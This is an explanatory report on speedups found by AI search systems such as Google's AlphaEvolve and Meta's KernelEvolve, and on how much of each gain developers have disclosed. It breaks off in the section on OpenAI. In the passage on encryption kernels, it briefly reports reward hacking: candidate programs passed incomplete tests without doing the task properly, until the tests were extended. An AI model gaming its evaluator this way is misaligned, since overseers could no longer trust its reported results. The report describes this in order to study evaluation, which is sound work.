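# How AI developers use, publish, patent or withhold training and kernel speedups found by AI

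## Kernels, schedulers and the choices open to a developer with a new speedup

Training a large AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The chips and their electricity are expensive, so a change that gets the same result from less chip time saves money every time it runs. AI systems have been finding such changes since at least 2024. The best-documented of these systems is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind program that uses language models to rewrite code. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system's public announcement, reports a 1% cut in the training time of Gemini, Google's family of language models, and the recovery of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

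A developer whose AI system finds a speedup can publish it, patent it, or use it without telling anyone. The choice affects what rivals can copy and how well outsiders can judge the pace of AI development. Developers have published little about how they choose, so most of the evidence comes from what they have disclosed and what they have left out.

### What the hardware does

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as a GPU (graphics processing unit) or Google's TPU (tensor processing unit). *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, describes a TPU as basically a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. To multiply two matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers, the chip copies chunks of them from this main memory into a much smaller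 on-chip memory, feeds the chunks to the multiplication unit and copies the result back. The on-chip memory can supply the unit about 22 times as fast as the main memory can.

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. The kernels that matter most in training are the ones for matrix multiplication, because a neural network stores what it has learned in large matrices of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and processes text by multiplying them with other matrices that represent the text. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* counts the cost. Multiplying a matrix of N rows and P columns by one of P rows and M columns takes about 2 × N × P × M operations. Training then needs two more multiplications of the same size: one to work out how each parameter should change, and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. That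 makes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word), and hence a well-known rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

By this rule, training a model with 16 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 10²³ operations. One TPU v5p running at its peak of 459 trillion operations per second would need more than six years to do them.

A step's share of the operations can differ widely from its share of the running time. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues profiled the training of BERT, an early Google language model, on Nvidia GPUs in *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020). Matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time. Normalisation steps, which rescale numbers between multiplications, made up 0.17% of the operations but 25.5% of the time, because the chip spent that time moving data. A kernel engineer can therefore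 save time without removing any arithmetic. These shares come from older chips and software, so they should not be read as current.

Tiling is one way to do it. A large matrix does not fit into on-chip memory, so the kernel cuts the multiplication into blocks, or tiles, and the size of the tiles decides how often the chip must fetch the same numbers again. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines* gives an approximate formula for the number of operations the chip performs per byte it moves. For 16-bit numbers and output tiles of *a* rows and *b* columns, it is

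operations per byte ≈ (a × b) ÷ (a + b)

A TPU v5e needs about 240 operations per byte to keep its multiplication unit busy. Tiles of 128 by 128 give 64 operations per byte, which would limit the chip to roughly a quarter of its peak speed. Tiles of 512 by 512 give 256, which is just enough.

Choosing tile sizes is harder than the formula makes it look. The *AlphaEvolve* white paper (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) lists the other factors: the shapes the multiplication unit handles best, the memory that neighbouring operations need, extra operations fused into the same kernel, and the compiler's quirks. Engineers can use a program to try many tile sizes, but they must repeat the search whenever the input shape changes. Alternatively, they can write a tiling heuristic, a rule that picks tile sizes for any shape, but that requires detailed knowledge of both the kernel and the chip.

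A scheduler assigns computing jobs to machines across a whole data centre. Google's is called Borg. Each job needs some processor capacity and some memory, so a machine with eight free processors but no free memory can't take another job, and those processors are called stranded resources. Novikov and colleagues treat the assignment as a packing problem in which machines are bins with two capacities and jobs are items with two sizes. A short rule scores each machine that could run a waiting job, based on the job's needs and the machine's free capacity. Borg weighs this score along with other objectives and sends the job to the machine with the highest priority.

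### Faster arithmetic and less arithmetic

A simple equation separates the kinds of gain:

training time ≈ operations ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a training run achieves, can be low. Ivanov and colleagues cite 30% for Megatron, a carefully optimised training system from 2019. A better tiling heuristic raises utilisation without changing the number of operations, so the finished model should be just as capable but cost less to train. A better scheduling rule lets the same machines take on more jobs without speeding up any single operation.

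Other gains come from reducing the number of operations. Sometimes the mathematical result stays identical, as when AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method in this setting, which goes back to Volker Strassen's work of 1969, needed 49. More often, developers aim to reach the same test scores with fewer parameters or tokens by changing the network design or training recipe. Some projects do both. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, quote engineers at Klarna, a payments company, who credit AlphaEvolve with architectural rewrites that doubled training throughput and improved model quality. This is a customer testimonial in a sales announcement, so it is limited evidence.

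The difference between kernel speedups and training recipes affects a developer's decision about disclosure. A tiling heuristic fits a particular chip, so a rival with different hardware may gain little from it, while a training recipe that needs less arithmetic could help on almost any chip. Kernel speedups are also hard to notice from outside, since customers see no difference in the finished model's answers. They are much faster to test as well, because timing a kernel takes moments, whereas developers have to train a model with a new recipe before they can score it.

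### The AlphaEvolve loop

In AlphaEvolve a person defines the problem and the system searches for the solution. Novikov and colleagues describe a loop with four steps.

1. An engineer supplies a seed program and marks the blocks of code that may change. The seed can be crude, as long as it runs. For the scheduling problem it was the rule Google already used.
2. Language models propose edits. Each prompt contains the current program, some earlier programs with their scores, and any background the engineer wants to add, and the model answers with blocks of replacement code. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large volume of quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
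3. An evaluator, the automatic test that the engineer wrote beforehand, runs each new program and returns one or more scores. It can start with small, easy tests and drop the failures before the expensive tests begin.
4. A database stores the programs with their scores and supplies the material for the next round of prompts. It preserves a variety of approaches alongside the top scorers, so that the search does not settle too early on one idea.

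When Novikov and colleagues removed the database and gave the language model the same initial program every time, results on two mathematical test problems became clearly worse. They did not run that comparison on kernels.

### Why efficiency problems suit this kind of search

Everything in the loop depends on the evaluator. Novikov and colleagues say that problems requiring manual experiments are outside the system's scope. Running time is close to an ideal score because a machine can measure it thousands of times, at low cost and without human judgement.

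In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google, used AlphaEvolve to speed up fully homomorphic encryption. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted, but it makes the calculation much slower. The team gave AlphaEvolve existing expert-written kernels as seeds and 100 TPU v5e chips for the evaluator, and scored each candidate by its measured delay. Within 24 hours the search had made a central operation of one encryption scheme 2.5 times as fast, cutting its time from 10 milliseconds to 4. One of the successive changes unrolled a loop so that the chip could reuse numbers it had already loaded. Another split a block of data in two so that loading overlapped with calculation. The largest single gain came from deleting a needless conversion between number formats.

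The method handles this sort of gradual progress best. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and found that it excelled where the score rose smoothly as solutions improved, and sometimes struggled elsewhere.

The evaluator must also check that a faster program still gives correct answers. This was easy for Google's two best-known gains. A tiling heuristic only decides how to divide a multiplication, and the scheduling rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, so neither can produce an invalid result. Edits to the calculation itself are riskier. Gorantala and colleagues found that their early tests did not cover every value in a lookup table, and they had to extend the tests to stop reward hacking, in which a program earns a high score without doing the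 task properly. They also found that speeding up an isolated operation did not speed up the complete procedure, which improved only when they scored it as a whole. A human programmer still reviews the winning code before it enters the library.

A rule can also fit the examples it was tuned on and fail on everything else. For the tiling heuristic, Novikov and colleagues collected input shapes from real users of the kernel, ran the search on half of them and tested the result on the other half. For the scheduling rule, they built a simulator from past records of Google's workloads, checked the rule on more recent records, and then measured its performance across Google's machines after deployment.

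### The four parts of a discovery

After a search, the developer has the discovered code, the search method, the test data and a figure for the gain. Each can become public without the others.

In Google's white paper, Novikov and colleagues give figures for both the scheduling rule and the tiling heuristic, and describe the search method at length. They print the scheduling rule, a seven-line function, but not the tiling heuristic, and they give no reason for the difference in the passage about the heuristic. They describe the test data, which consists of workload records and kernel shapes, in a few sentences but do not print it.

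Outsiders' options depend on which parts are missing. From the figure alone, they learn that a gain exists and roughly how large it is. With the search method, they can look for their own gains. Programmers soon built similar open-source systems, and Georgiev and colleagues name OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Outsiders can use the discovered code immediately if it suits their machines, but they can't confirm the figure without the test data. For example, running Google's scheduling rule on their own jobs wouldn't confirm the 0.7% figure, because it refers to Google's jobs and machines.

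### The developer's options

Six courses are open to a developer with a new speedup.

- Full publication releases the figure, the method and the discovered code, with enough of the tests for others to repeat the work. Gorantala and colleagues come close for one of their two encryption schemes: they link each change to a public edit in Jaxite, Google's open-source encryption library, and they print the prompts as well. Their kernels serve encryption, however, and not the training of Google's models.
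- Delayed publication releases the same material after a period of private use. The scheduling rule had been running in Google's data centres for more than a year when Google DeepMind announced it.
- A number-only announcement gives the size of the gain without the discovered code. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first public year, has several. One is a 20% cut in the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage. For new rules on what to keep in fast memory, the review omits even the size of the gain and reports only that the search took two days instead of months.
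- A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time, and in return the owner must describe publicly how it works.
- Quiet deployment means using the gain inside the company with no public statement about it, and perhaps protecting it as a trade secret. Nobody outside can count such cases, so their frequency is unknown.
- Selling access to the search tool earns money from the method while the developer's own discoveries stay at home. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. As Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius explain, the customer supplies the seed program and the evaluator, runs the evaluator on computers of its own choice and sends back the scores. The test data can therefore stay with the customer, although Google's service generates the candidate programs.

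A developer can combine these courses, even within one document. The white paper printed the scheduling rule but gave only numbers for the tiling heuristic. Keeping quiet is easier to reverse than publishing code, because a silent company can later announce a figure and then release the code, but no company can withdraw code that rivals have already copied. A developer unsure what a speedup is worth to others therefore has a reason to wait, even if it has no settled policy of secrecy. Until it publishes, outsiders cannot tell whether it is delaying or has decided never to publish.

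## What AlphaEvolve found at Google and what Google disclosed

Google DeepMind has reported AlphaEvolve's gains inside Google in two rounds. In May 2025 it published an announcement and a white paper on four engineering problems: job scheduling, the tiling of a matrix multiplication kernel, a circuit in Google's TPU chips, and the code that runs attention, a central operation of language models. A review in May 2026 added gains in databases, caches, compilers and chip design. Every figure in both rounds comes from Google, and nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed any of them. The level of detail Google disclosed varies a good deal by gain. Outsiders can examine the scheduling rule most closely, because Google published the rule itself.

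### The scheduling rule

The white paper by Novikov and colleagues gives the rule as a short Python function. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the waiting job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. Then

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the machine with the highest score wins, as far as this rule is concerned. (The printed code calls *c* and *m* "residuals", which is confusing, because they measure what the job takes and not what remains.)

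Take a job that needs 4 CPUs (processors) and 16 GB of memory, and four machines with room for it.

| Free capacity | c | m | c + m | m/c + c/m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| 8 CPUs, 128 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 4.25 | −4.875 |
| 40 CPUs, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −2.2 |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 |

The job goes to the third machine, and the second comes last.

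The second machine scores lower because of the terms m/c + c/m, which compare the memory the job needs per CPU with the memory the machine has free per CPU. The terms add up to 2, their minimum, when the two amounts are equal, and the sum grows without limit as the amounts diverge. Here the job needs 4 GB per CPU and the second machine has 16 GB free per CPU. Two such jobs would use up its CPUs and leave 96 GB of stranded memory. The low score keeps the machine available for jobs that need a lot of memory, such as one that needs 4 CPUs and 64 GB, which would score −3.0 there.

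The other part, c + m, is smaller on a machine with more free capacity, and it can't exceed 2 because the job has to fit. Among machines that match the job equally well, the one with the most room therefore scores highest. This is a little surprising in a packing rule, since the textbook method, best fit, would choose the fourth machine, which the job fills exactly.

An extreme mismatch outweighs any difference in room. If the machine's free memory per CPU is more than about 3.7 times what the job needs, or less than about 1/3.7 of it, the mismatch terms alone exceed 4. Any perfectly matched machine then scores higher, even one the job would fill completely.

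Borg's engineers were trying to avoid stranded resources before AlphaEvolve. According to *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025), Borg first used a variant of E-PVM, the opposite of best fit. Best fit packs jobs tightly, so a job that suddenly needs more than its owner asked for can push others off the machine. Google later moved to a hybrid meant to reduce the gaps between free resources. The survey takes this description from a 2015 paper, so the hybrid may not be the rule that AlphaEvolve replaced.

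Novikov and colleagues publish the rule that AlphaEvolve found, but not the rule it replaced or the other objectives that Borg weighs alongside the score. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much better the new rule is.

### How solid the 0.7% is

Google tested the rule in a simulator before deploying it everywhere. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results, and that the rule recovered an average of 0.7% of computing resources.

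This is better evidence than a simulation alone, but the white paper leaves out details needed to judge it. It gives no simulator figure to compare with the 0.7%, no measurement period and no range around the average. It does not explain how the engineers separated the rule's effect from other changes in Google's workload. Once the whole fleet uses a new rule, no machines remain on the old one. Google may have compared the two during a gradual rollout, but the white paper does not mention one.

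The 0.7% is a share of all Google's computing resources, not just the stranded ones. In a hypothetical fleet of a million identical machines, that would be 7,000 machines. Novikov and colleagues do not report how much capacity was stranded beforehand, so the rule may have removed most of the waste or only a small part.

The figure also doesn't show that Google gained 0.7% more computing power for training AI. The printed rule is based only on processors and memory, and the white paper does not connect the recovered capacity to accelerators. That capacity could help AI development indirectly, since training also needs ordinary machines to prepare data and run experiments, but Google has published no figure for this.

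### Why Google preferred code to a neural network

Google could have placed the jobs with a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Novikov and colleagues chose AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and because engineers could read it, debug it, predict its behaviour and deploy it easily. The practical reasons are easier to accept than the performance claim, which readers have to take on trust because Novikov and colleagues give no performance figures for the neural network.

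Google Research's *Solving virtual machine puzzles* describes how engineers on a separate project added a learned model to the same scheduler, Borg. Developers usually run such a model on dedicated servers. Borg would then have depended on servers that it was also scheduling, and a failure of the model could have spread to the scheduler. The engineers avoided this circular dependency by compiling the model directly into Borg's program. A seven-line function doesn't have this problem because it needs no servers of its own.

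Choosing a scheduling rule over a trained network also affected what Google could disclose. The whole rule fits on a page, and a reader can work out by hand what it does. A trained network might have millions of parameters, and even releasing it in full would not have explained its decisions.

### Could outsiders test the rule?

Researchers could partly test the published rule using a public record of the jobs on eight Borg clusters during May 2019, which Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues (2020) analysed in *Borg*. They could replay those jobs in a simulator, once with the rule and once with best fit or another standard method, and compare the stranded resources. The rule uses only ratios, so it would work whatever units the record uses. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

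A test of this kind would show whether the rule packs jobs better than textbook methods do. It would not confirm the 0.7% figure, because the jobs date from several years before AlphaEvolve and the test would lack Google's previous rule and Borg's other objectives. Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, so a poor result on another company's machines wouldn't refute Google's claim either.

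### The tiling heuristic

Novikov and colleagues report an average kernel speedup of 23% over the tiling heuristic that Google's experts had written, and a 1% cut in Gemini's overall training time. The evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs, so the kernel figure comes from measured running times.

Google did not disclose how much of Gemini's training time this kernel takes up, but the two figures allow an estimate:

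kernel's share of training time ≈ share of training time saved ÷ share of kernel's time saved

The answer depends on what "23% speedup" means, because engineers use the phrase in two ways.

- If the kernel now runs 1.23 times as fast, each call takes 1 ÷ 1.23, or 81.3%, of the old time, and saves 18.7%. The kernel's share was then 1% ÷ 18.7%, or about 5.3%.
- If the kernel's running time fell by 23%, its share was 1% ÷ 23%, or about 4.3%.

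Rounding adds more uncertainty than the choice between these readings. A reported 1% could mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the share between roughly 2% and 8%. The estimate also assumes that every second saved in the kernel shortens training by a second. If the chips sometimes wait for other work, a faster kernel saves less, and the true share is higher.

By this estimate, training would be only about 5% shorter even if this kernel took no time at all. Matrix multiplication took 61% of the running time in Ivanov and colleagues' older measurements of BERT, so Gemini's training probably includes many other matrix multiplications that the new heuristic does not affect. A developer that wants to cut training time by 10% or 20% through kernel work has to improve many kernels.

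Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate". They note that Gemini, through AlphaEvolve, has sped up its own training, and they estimate that each round of this feedback takes months. Ten successive changes that each cut training time by 1% would save a little under 10% in total.

The white paper leaves several questions about the measurement open.

- Novikov and colleagues don't specify whether the 23% comes only from the input shapes that they held back for testing.
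- Some shapes must occur more often in training than others. If the average counts every shape equally, it may not match the time saved in a real run.
- The comparison is with a rule written by experts, and not with a program that searches for good tile sizes for each shape.
- They do not explain whether they timed whole training runs or calculated the 1% from the kernel's share.
- They describe the work as optimising one important kernel, yet give the 23% as an average "across all kernels".

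Google's disclosures about AlphaEvolve also omit the Gemini version, the TPU generation, and the length and cost of a training run. A 1% cut would save one day of a 100-day run, but without these details outsiders cannot convert the percentage into chip-hours or dollars.

The two documents from 2025 give different estimates of how much engineering time the search saved. In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve replaced weeks of expert effort with days of automated experiments. The white paper puts the expert effort at several months. Neither document counts the people involved, so the difference may come from two ways of describing the same project. It does suggest that the estimates are unsuitable for precise calculations.

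### Where the tiling code might be

The white paper does not print the tiling heuristic. Its appendices contain only mathematics, and it refers readers to a public notebook for the new matrix multiplication algorithms and other mathematical results. No published copy of the heuristic has turned up elsewhere, but Google publishes a lot of kernel code, and the heuristic could be in one of those libraries without a label connecting it to AlphaEvolve.

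Even without the code, the white paper shows that an expert-written rule left considerable room for improvement, which is useful to engineers planning a similar search.

### The 48-multiplication algorithm is a separate result

Readers often confuse the kernel speedup with AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result, the 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, because both concern matrix multiplication and appeared in the same white paper. News coverage has added to the confusion. Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*, a reprint of a *Nature* report, described the new method and said that such calculations help to train neural networks, but didn't mention the tiling heuristic.

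AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method and the kernel speedup in separate searches. In the first, it improved a program that looks for new multiplication schemes. In the second, it changed only the tiling heuristic, which determines how the chip divides up the work, so the chip still does the same arithmetic. Novikov and colleagues attribute the 1% to the tiling heuristic and do not claim that Gemini's training uses the 48-multiplication method.

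There is also reason to doubt that the method would help in training. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, examined it soon after the announcement in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis, 2025). He points out that some of the method's steps multiply complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Each complex multiplication requires three real multiplications, so for real matrices the method would need between 50 real multiplications, if only one step is complex, and 144, if all 48 are. Strassen's older method needs 49. Davis thinks the new method might save time in long series of high-precision calculations with complex matrices, which he considers rare. He stresses that he is not an expert on the subject, but the arithmetic is simple, and neural networks normally use real numbers.

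### The attention kernel

The white paper's other kernel result concerns attention, the operation a language model uses to relate each word in a text to the others. Most developers compute it with an algorithm called FlashAttention. At Google, the XLA compiler translates the FlashAttention kernel and the surrounding code into instructions for a particular chip, producing several intermediate versions. Engineers use these versions for debugging and do not normally edit them, but Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve edit them directly.

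The kernel became 32% faster, and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster. The speedup for the whole module must be between the two, but the white paper doesn't report it. In the announcement, Novikov and colleagues gave the kernel speedup as "up to" 32.5%, which suggests a best case, while the white paper presents 32% as the result for one configuration.

This result differs from the tiling heuristic in two ways. The configuration belongs to a model that Google runs on GPUs to answer users' requests, so the speedup doesn't shorten training. Google also has not said that it uses the new code. The white paper discusses the potential for adding such changes to compilers, and the announcement refers to future savings.

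The attention search was also riskier, because AlphaEvolve edited the calculation itself. InfoQ (2026), a software news site, warns that this kind of search can produce fast code with subtle errors that the tests miss. Novikov and colleagues guarded against this by comparing every candidate with the original code on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. The team has not published the code or the experts' analysis, or named the model or the GPU.

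### The TPU circuit

The fourth result from 2025 is a change to the hardware itself. Chip designers describe a circuit in a language such as Verilog, and synthesis software turns the description into a detailed design. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog for an already heavily optimised arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit and asked it to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers checked it, and Google included it in an upcoming chip.

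In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues add that the synthesis tools found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve. They argue that finding the improvement earlier in the design process is valuable, which is reasonable, but they don't measure that value or give a figure for the area or power saved. In the announcement, they present the rewrite as a success and don't mention the synthesis tools, so anyone who read only the announcement would think more of the result than the white paper justifies.

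The white paper claims that AlphaEvolve can work in any programming language, but Davis objected that he found no sign of experiments in anything but Python. He seems to have overlooked the circuit, which AlphaEvolve edited in Verilog, and the attention code, which it edited in the compiler's intermediate language.

### The gains announced in May 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as a core part of its infrastructure. The 2026 review by Novikov and colleagues covers many fields, from genetics to electricity grids, and describes each of Google's internal gains in only a sentence or two.

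The most precise figure is a 20% cut in the amount of data the Spanner database writes to storage for each byte a user saves, a ratio called write amplification. Databases of this type first store new data in separate files and later merge them, a process called compaction. Each merge writes old data to storage again, so the database writes much more than users save. AlphaEvolve lowered the ratio by improving the rules for compaction. If Spanner used to write 10 bytes for every byte a user saved, it would now write 8. The review doesn't give the actual ratio or the effect on cost or speed. Merging less often can also slow down reads, and the review doesn't mention whether that happened.

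The review reports that the search for new cache replacement rules, which decide what data to remove when a fast memory is full, took two days instead of months. It gives no other results for these rules, so how much they save is unclear.

The compiler work cut the storage that software takes up by nearly 9%. According to the review, AlphaEvolve provided "insights" for new optimisation strategies, so human engineers may have written the final code. Slides from October 2025 on the website of LLVM (2025), an open-source compiler project, show how Google used AlphaEvolve to search for better compiler rules and include part of the code that AlphaEvolve could change. The slides are labelled "Proprietary + Confidential", although anyone can download them. They may describe the work behind the 9% cut, but the review does not mention them.

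In the review, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind and Google Research, also describes a circuit so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. This could be the 2025 rewrite, which Google had also planned for an upcoming chip, but that rewrite simply removed unnecessary bits, which fits poorly with Dean's description. Either AlphaEvolve has since found a more impressive circuit, or Google now describes the old one in grander terms. The review contains no figure or design that would show which is true.

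The review by Novikov and colleagues doesn't update the two best-known figures from 2025, as it reports no further cut in Gemini's training time and no new scheduling gain. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve has rapidly advanced "neural network building blocks" and helped with synthetic data, which is computer-generated training material. Such advances could affect training more than a tiling heuristic does, but the review gives no numbers or details. The public record doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve found no further training speedups worth reporting or Google found some and kept them private.

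### What outside experts could judge

Davis, one of the few outside experts to comment on the infrastructure gains in writing, calls them impressive but declines to evaluate them in depth because "not enough information is given" and he lacks the expertise. In the Nature report that Scientific American reprinted, Huan Sun of Ohio State University said she would stay sceptical until a broader community had tested the system. Simon Frieder, a mathematician at the University of Oxford, preferred to wait for an open-source version. Several such versions now exist and show that the search method works, but they cannot show what it saved at Google.

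A Google Cloud page promoting AlphaEvolve to customers repeats the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures. It adds no new measurements, so the repetition can make the figures look better supported than they are.

Davis also listed what he hoped Google would publish: the problems on which AlphaEvolve failed to improve, the human time, the number of attempts with different settings, and the computing power used. He was writing about the mathematical problems, but the same gaps exist in the infrastructure results. For mathematics, Novikov and colleagues at least report a success rate. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer on about 75% of more than 50 problems and improved on it in about 20%. For infrastructure, they present four problems, all with good results, and do not mention how many others they tried. The successes are real either way, but they would show that the system is remarkably reliable if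 Google attempted five problems, and would be much weaker evidence of what the next search will find if it attempted a hundred.

Google also has not published how much computing the searches used, so the net gain cannot be calculated from the saving it reported. Novikov and colleagues write that thousands of candidate programs are enough for a search and that the system can use about 100 hours of computing on each one. At that rate, a search of 2,000 candidates would take 200,000 hours. Timing a kernel should take far less, and a permanent 1% cut in training time would probably save more computing than even a large search uses.

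Google was far more open about the mathematical results. It released them in a public notebook, along with code to check them. One result is an arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Anyone can confirm it by running a short program on the coordinates. Georgiev and colleagues also described mathematical problems on which AlphaEvolve did badly. Google doesn't appear to have published a similar account for its infrastructure.

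Secrecy explains only part of this difference. Anyone can check a list of coordinates directly, wherever it comes from, but a claim about Google's computing resources depends on machines and jobs that outsiders cannot observe. Google could have published the tiling heuristic, the old scheduling rule and some anonymised test data so that outsiders could check that the new rules beat the old ones on those examples. Outsiders would still have needed Google's internal measurements to confirm the company-wide effect.

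The table gives the record for each gain except the encryption kernels, for which Google published much of the code. "None found" means no published example has turned up.

| Gain | Figure | Method | Code | Data | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling rule (2025) | 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Described | New rule printed; old rule missing | Google's simulator and test workloads not in the white paper; separate public record from 2019 | None found |
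| Tiling heuristic (2025) | 23% kernel speedup; 1% off Gemini's training time | Described | None found | Input shapes not in the white paper | None found |
| Attention kernel (2025) | 32% in the white paper; "up to" 32.5% in the announcement | Described | None found | Model and GPU not named | None found |
| Code around the attention kernel (2025) | 15% speedup | Described | None found | Model and GPU not named | None found |
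| TPU circuit rewrite (2025) | None | Described briefly | None found | None found | None found; synthesis tools made the same improvement |
| Spanner compaction (2026) | 20% lower write amplification | One sentence | None found | None found | None found |
| Cache replacement (2026) | Search time only: two days instead of months | One sentence | None found | None found | None found |
| Compiler strategies (2026) | Nearly 9% less storage for software | One sentence; earlier slides on what may be the same work | Part of the code on those slides | None found | None found |
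| TPU circuit in the 2026 review | None | A quotation from Jeff Dean | None found | None found | None found |

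## AI-found speedups at other developers

Other developers use AI systems to speed up their own computing. Meta and OpenAI report speedups in production systems, Nvidia has published an agent's work on attention kernels, and Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up a piece of training code. As with Google's claims, it matters how much each developer has published and whether anyone outside the company has checked the result.

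Meta published one complete kernel with a test script, while Google published less for its tiling heuristic. Outsiders are publicly known to have tested code from only one of these developers, the Japanese startup Sakana AI, and they found that some of its claimed speedups were false.

### Meta's production gains

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), an engineering blog post, describes a system of the same name in which language models write kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs, ordinary processors and MTIA, Meta's own accelerator. Meta reports two gains in production. On MTIA, training throughput, the amount of data a training run processes per second, rose by more than 25% for an advertising model. On Nvidia GPUs, inference throughput rose by more than 60% for Andromeda, another advertising model. (Inference means running a finished model to serve users.)

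Meta's 25% rise in throughput cuts the time for the same training run by 20% (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). That is far more than the 1% Google reported for Gemini, but Google improved a single kernel that its experts had already tuned. Meta's new kernels covered several kinds of operation, on a chip with fewer ready-made kernels than Nvidia's GPUs have. Meta does not name the model it trained on MTIA or give the length of a training run, so outsiders cannot convert the percentage into chip-hours.

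KernelEvolve searches much as AlphaEvolve does, and its evaluator also records where the chip loses time. A search may go through hundreds of versions in a few hours, whereas Meta estimates an expert would need weeks.

MTIA's manuals are private and no public language model has learned to program it, so Meta stores the manuals in a library that the system reads from as it works. If a kernel is waiting for memory, for example, the system retrieves the pages on memory. After a successful search, the system adds the lessons to the library. Meta also uses the search records to train its own smaller models.

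Meta calls these records "rare and valuable", and they may well be worth more to it than any single kernel. The accompanying research paper, *KernelEvolve* (Liao et al., 2025), notes that new hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months and makes existing optimisations obsolete. The library and the records stay useful for longer. Meta describes both but, as far as the public record shows, has published neither.

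### Why the same kernel can be 4.7 times as fast or barely faster

Liao and colleagues report speedups of 1.25 to 17 times for individual kernels, compared with the versions in PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks. The largest speedup was for a normalisation step on MTIA that runs only during training.

These multiples depend heavily on how fast the PyTorch version is. Liao and colleagues show this with a convolution, which slides a small window along a user's history to pick out patterns. PyTorch offers a direct method and a faster workaround. KernelEvolve's kernels were 4.71 times as fast as the workaround on the latest MTIA chip, 1.62 times as fast on Nvidia's H100 and only 1.06 times as fast on AMD's MI350. Nvidia's engineers have been tuning their convolution code for years, so there was less room to improve it.

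The kernels are also specialised. Meta tuned the H100 version for the input sizes in its advertising models, and on one much larger input it ran at about half the speed of the workaround. Meta's software switches back to PyTorch in such cases. A rival with different models would need to do the same, or search for its own kernels.

### The kernel Meta printed

An appendix to the paper contains the full source code of a convolution kernel, the two PyTorch methods it is compared with, and a script that tests all three. Anyone with a suitable GPU can run the script. Liao and colleagues picked the kernel at random from a pool of good ones, so it may not be Meta's best. They could not publish production data, so the script generates random numbers with the same statistical properties, which they report give an equivalent speedup. The kernel is written in Triton, and Meta's internal version of that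 language differs slightly from the public one.

The timings behind Meta's speedup figure include the time spent rearranging the model's parameters, which the kernel has to do before it can start. The printed script has an option to do this once and store the result, but Meta left it switched off. Using it would have made the kernel look faster than it is on a first run.

Readers can also check the listed speedups against the published timings. For a different kernel, which shortens users' histories, one row lists a speedup of 1.0 but gives times of 0.313 milliseconds for the kernel and 0.148 for PyTorch, which would make the kernel about half as fast. The 1.0 may assume that Meta would switch back to PyTorch in that case, but the table does not explain it.

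Meta makes two stronger claims in the blog post than in the paper. The post says the system's kernels were correct and faster than PyTorch on all 250 problems in KernelBench, a public test set, whereas the paper presents the perfect score as a correctness result. The post also claims "bitwise accuracy", meaning results identical down to the last digit, but the paper describes comparisons that allow small differences. Such tolerances are normal, because adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding.

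Nobody outside Meta appears to have published a rerun of the printed kernel. A successful rerun would confirm the speedup of one operation, but not the 25% and 60% gains, which depend on Meta's models and traffic.

### OpenAI's serving code

OpenAI's claims concern inference. The company says that GPT-5.5, working through OpenAI's coding agent Codex, analysed weeks of production traffic and wrote new load-balancing rules that raised token-generation speed by more than 20%. This account comes from *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow*, an issue of Natural20's AI newsletter. Load balancing divides incoming requests among accelerators so that some do not sit idle while others have a queue.

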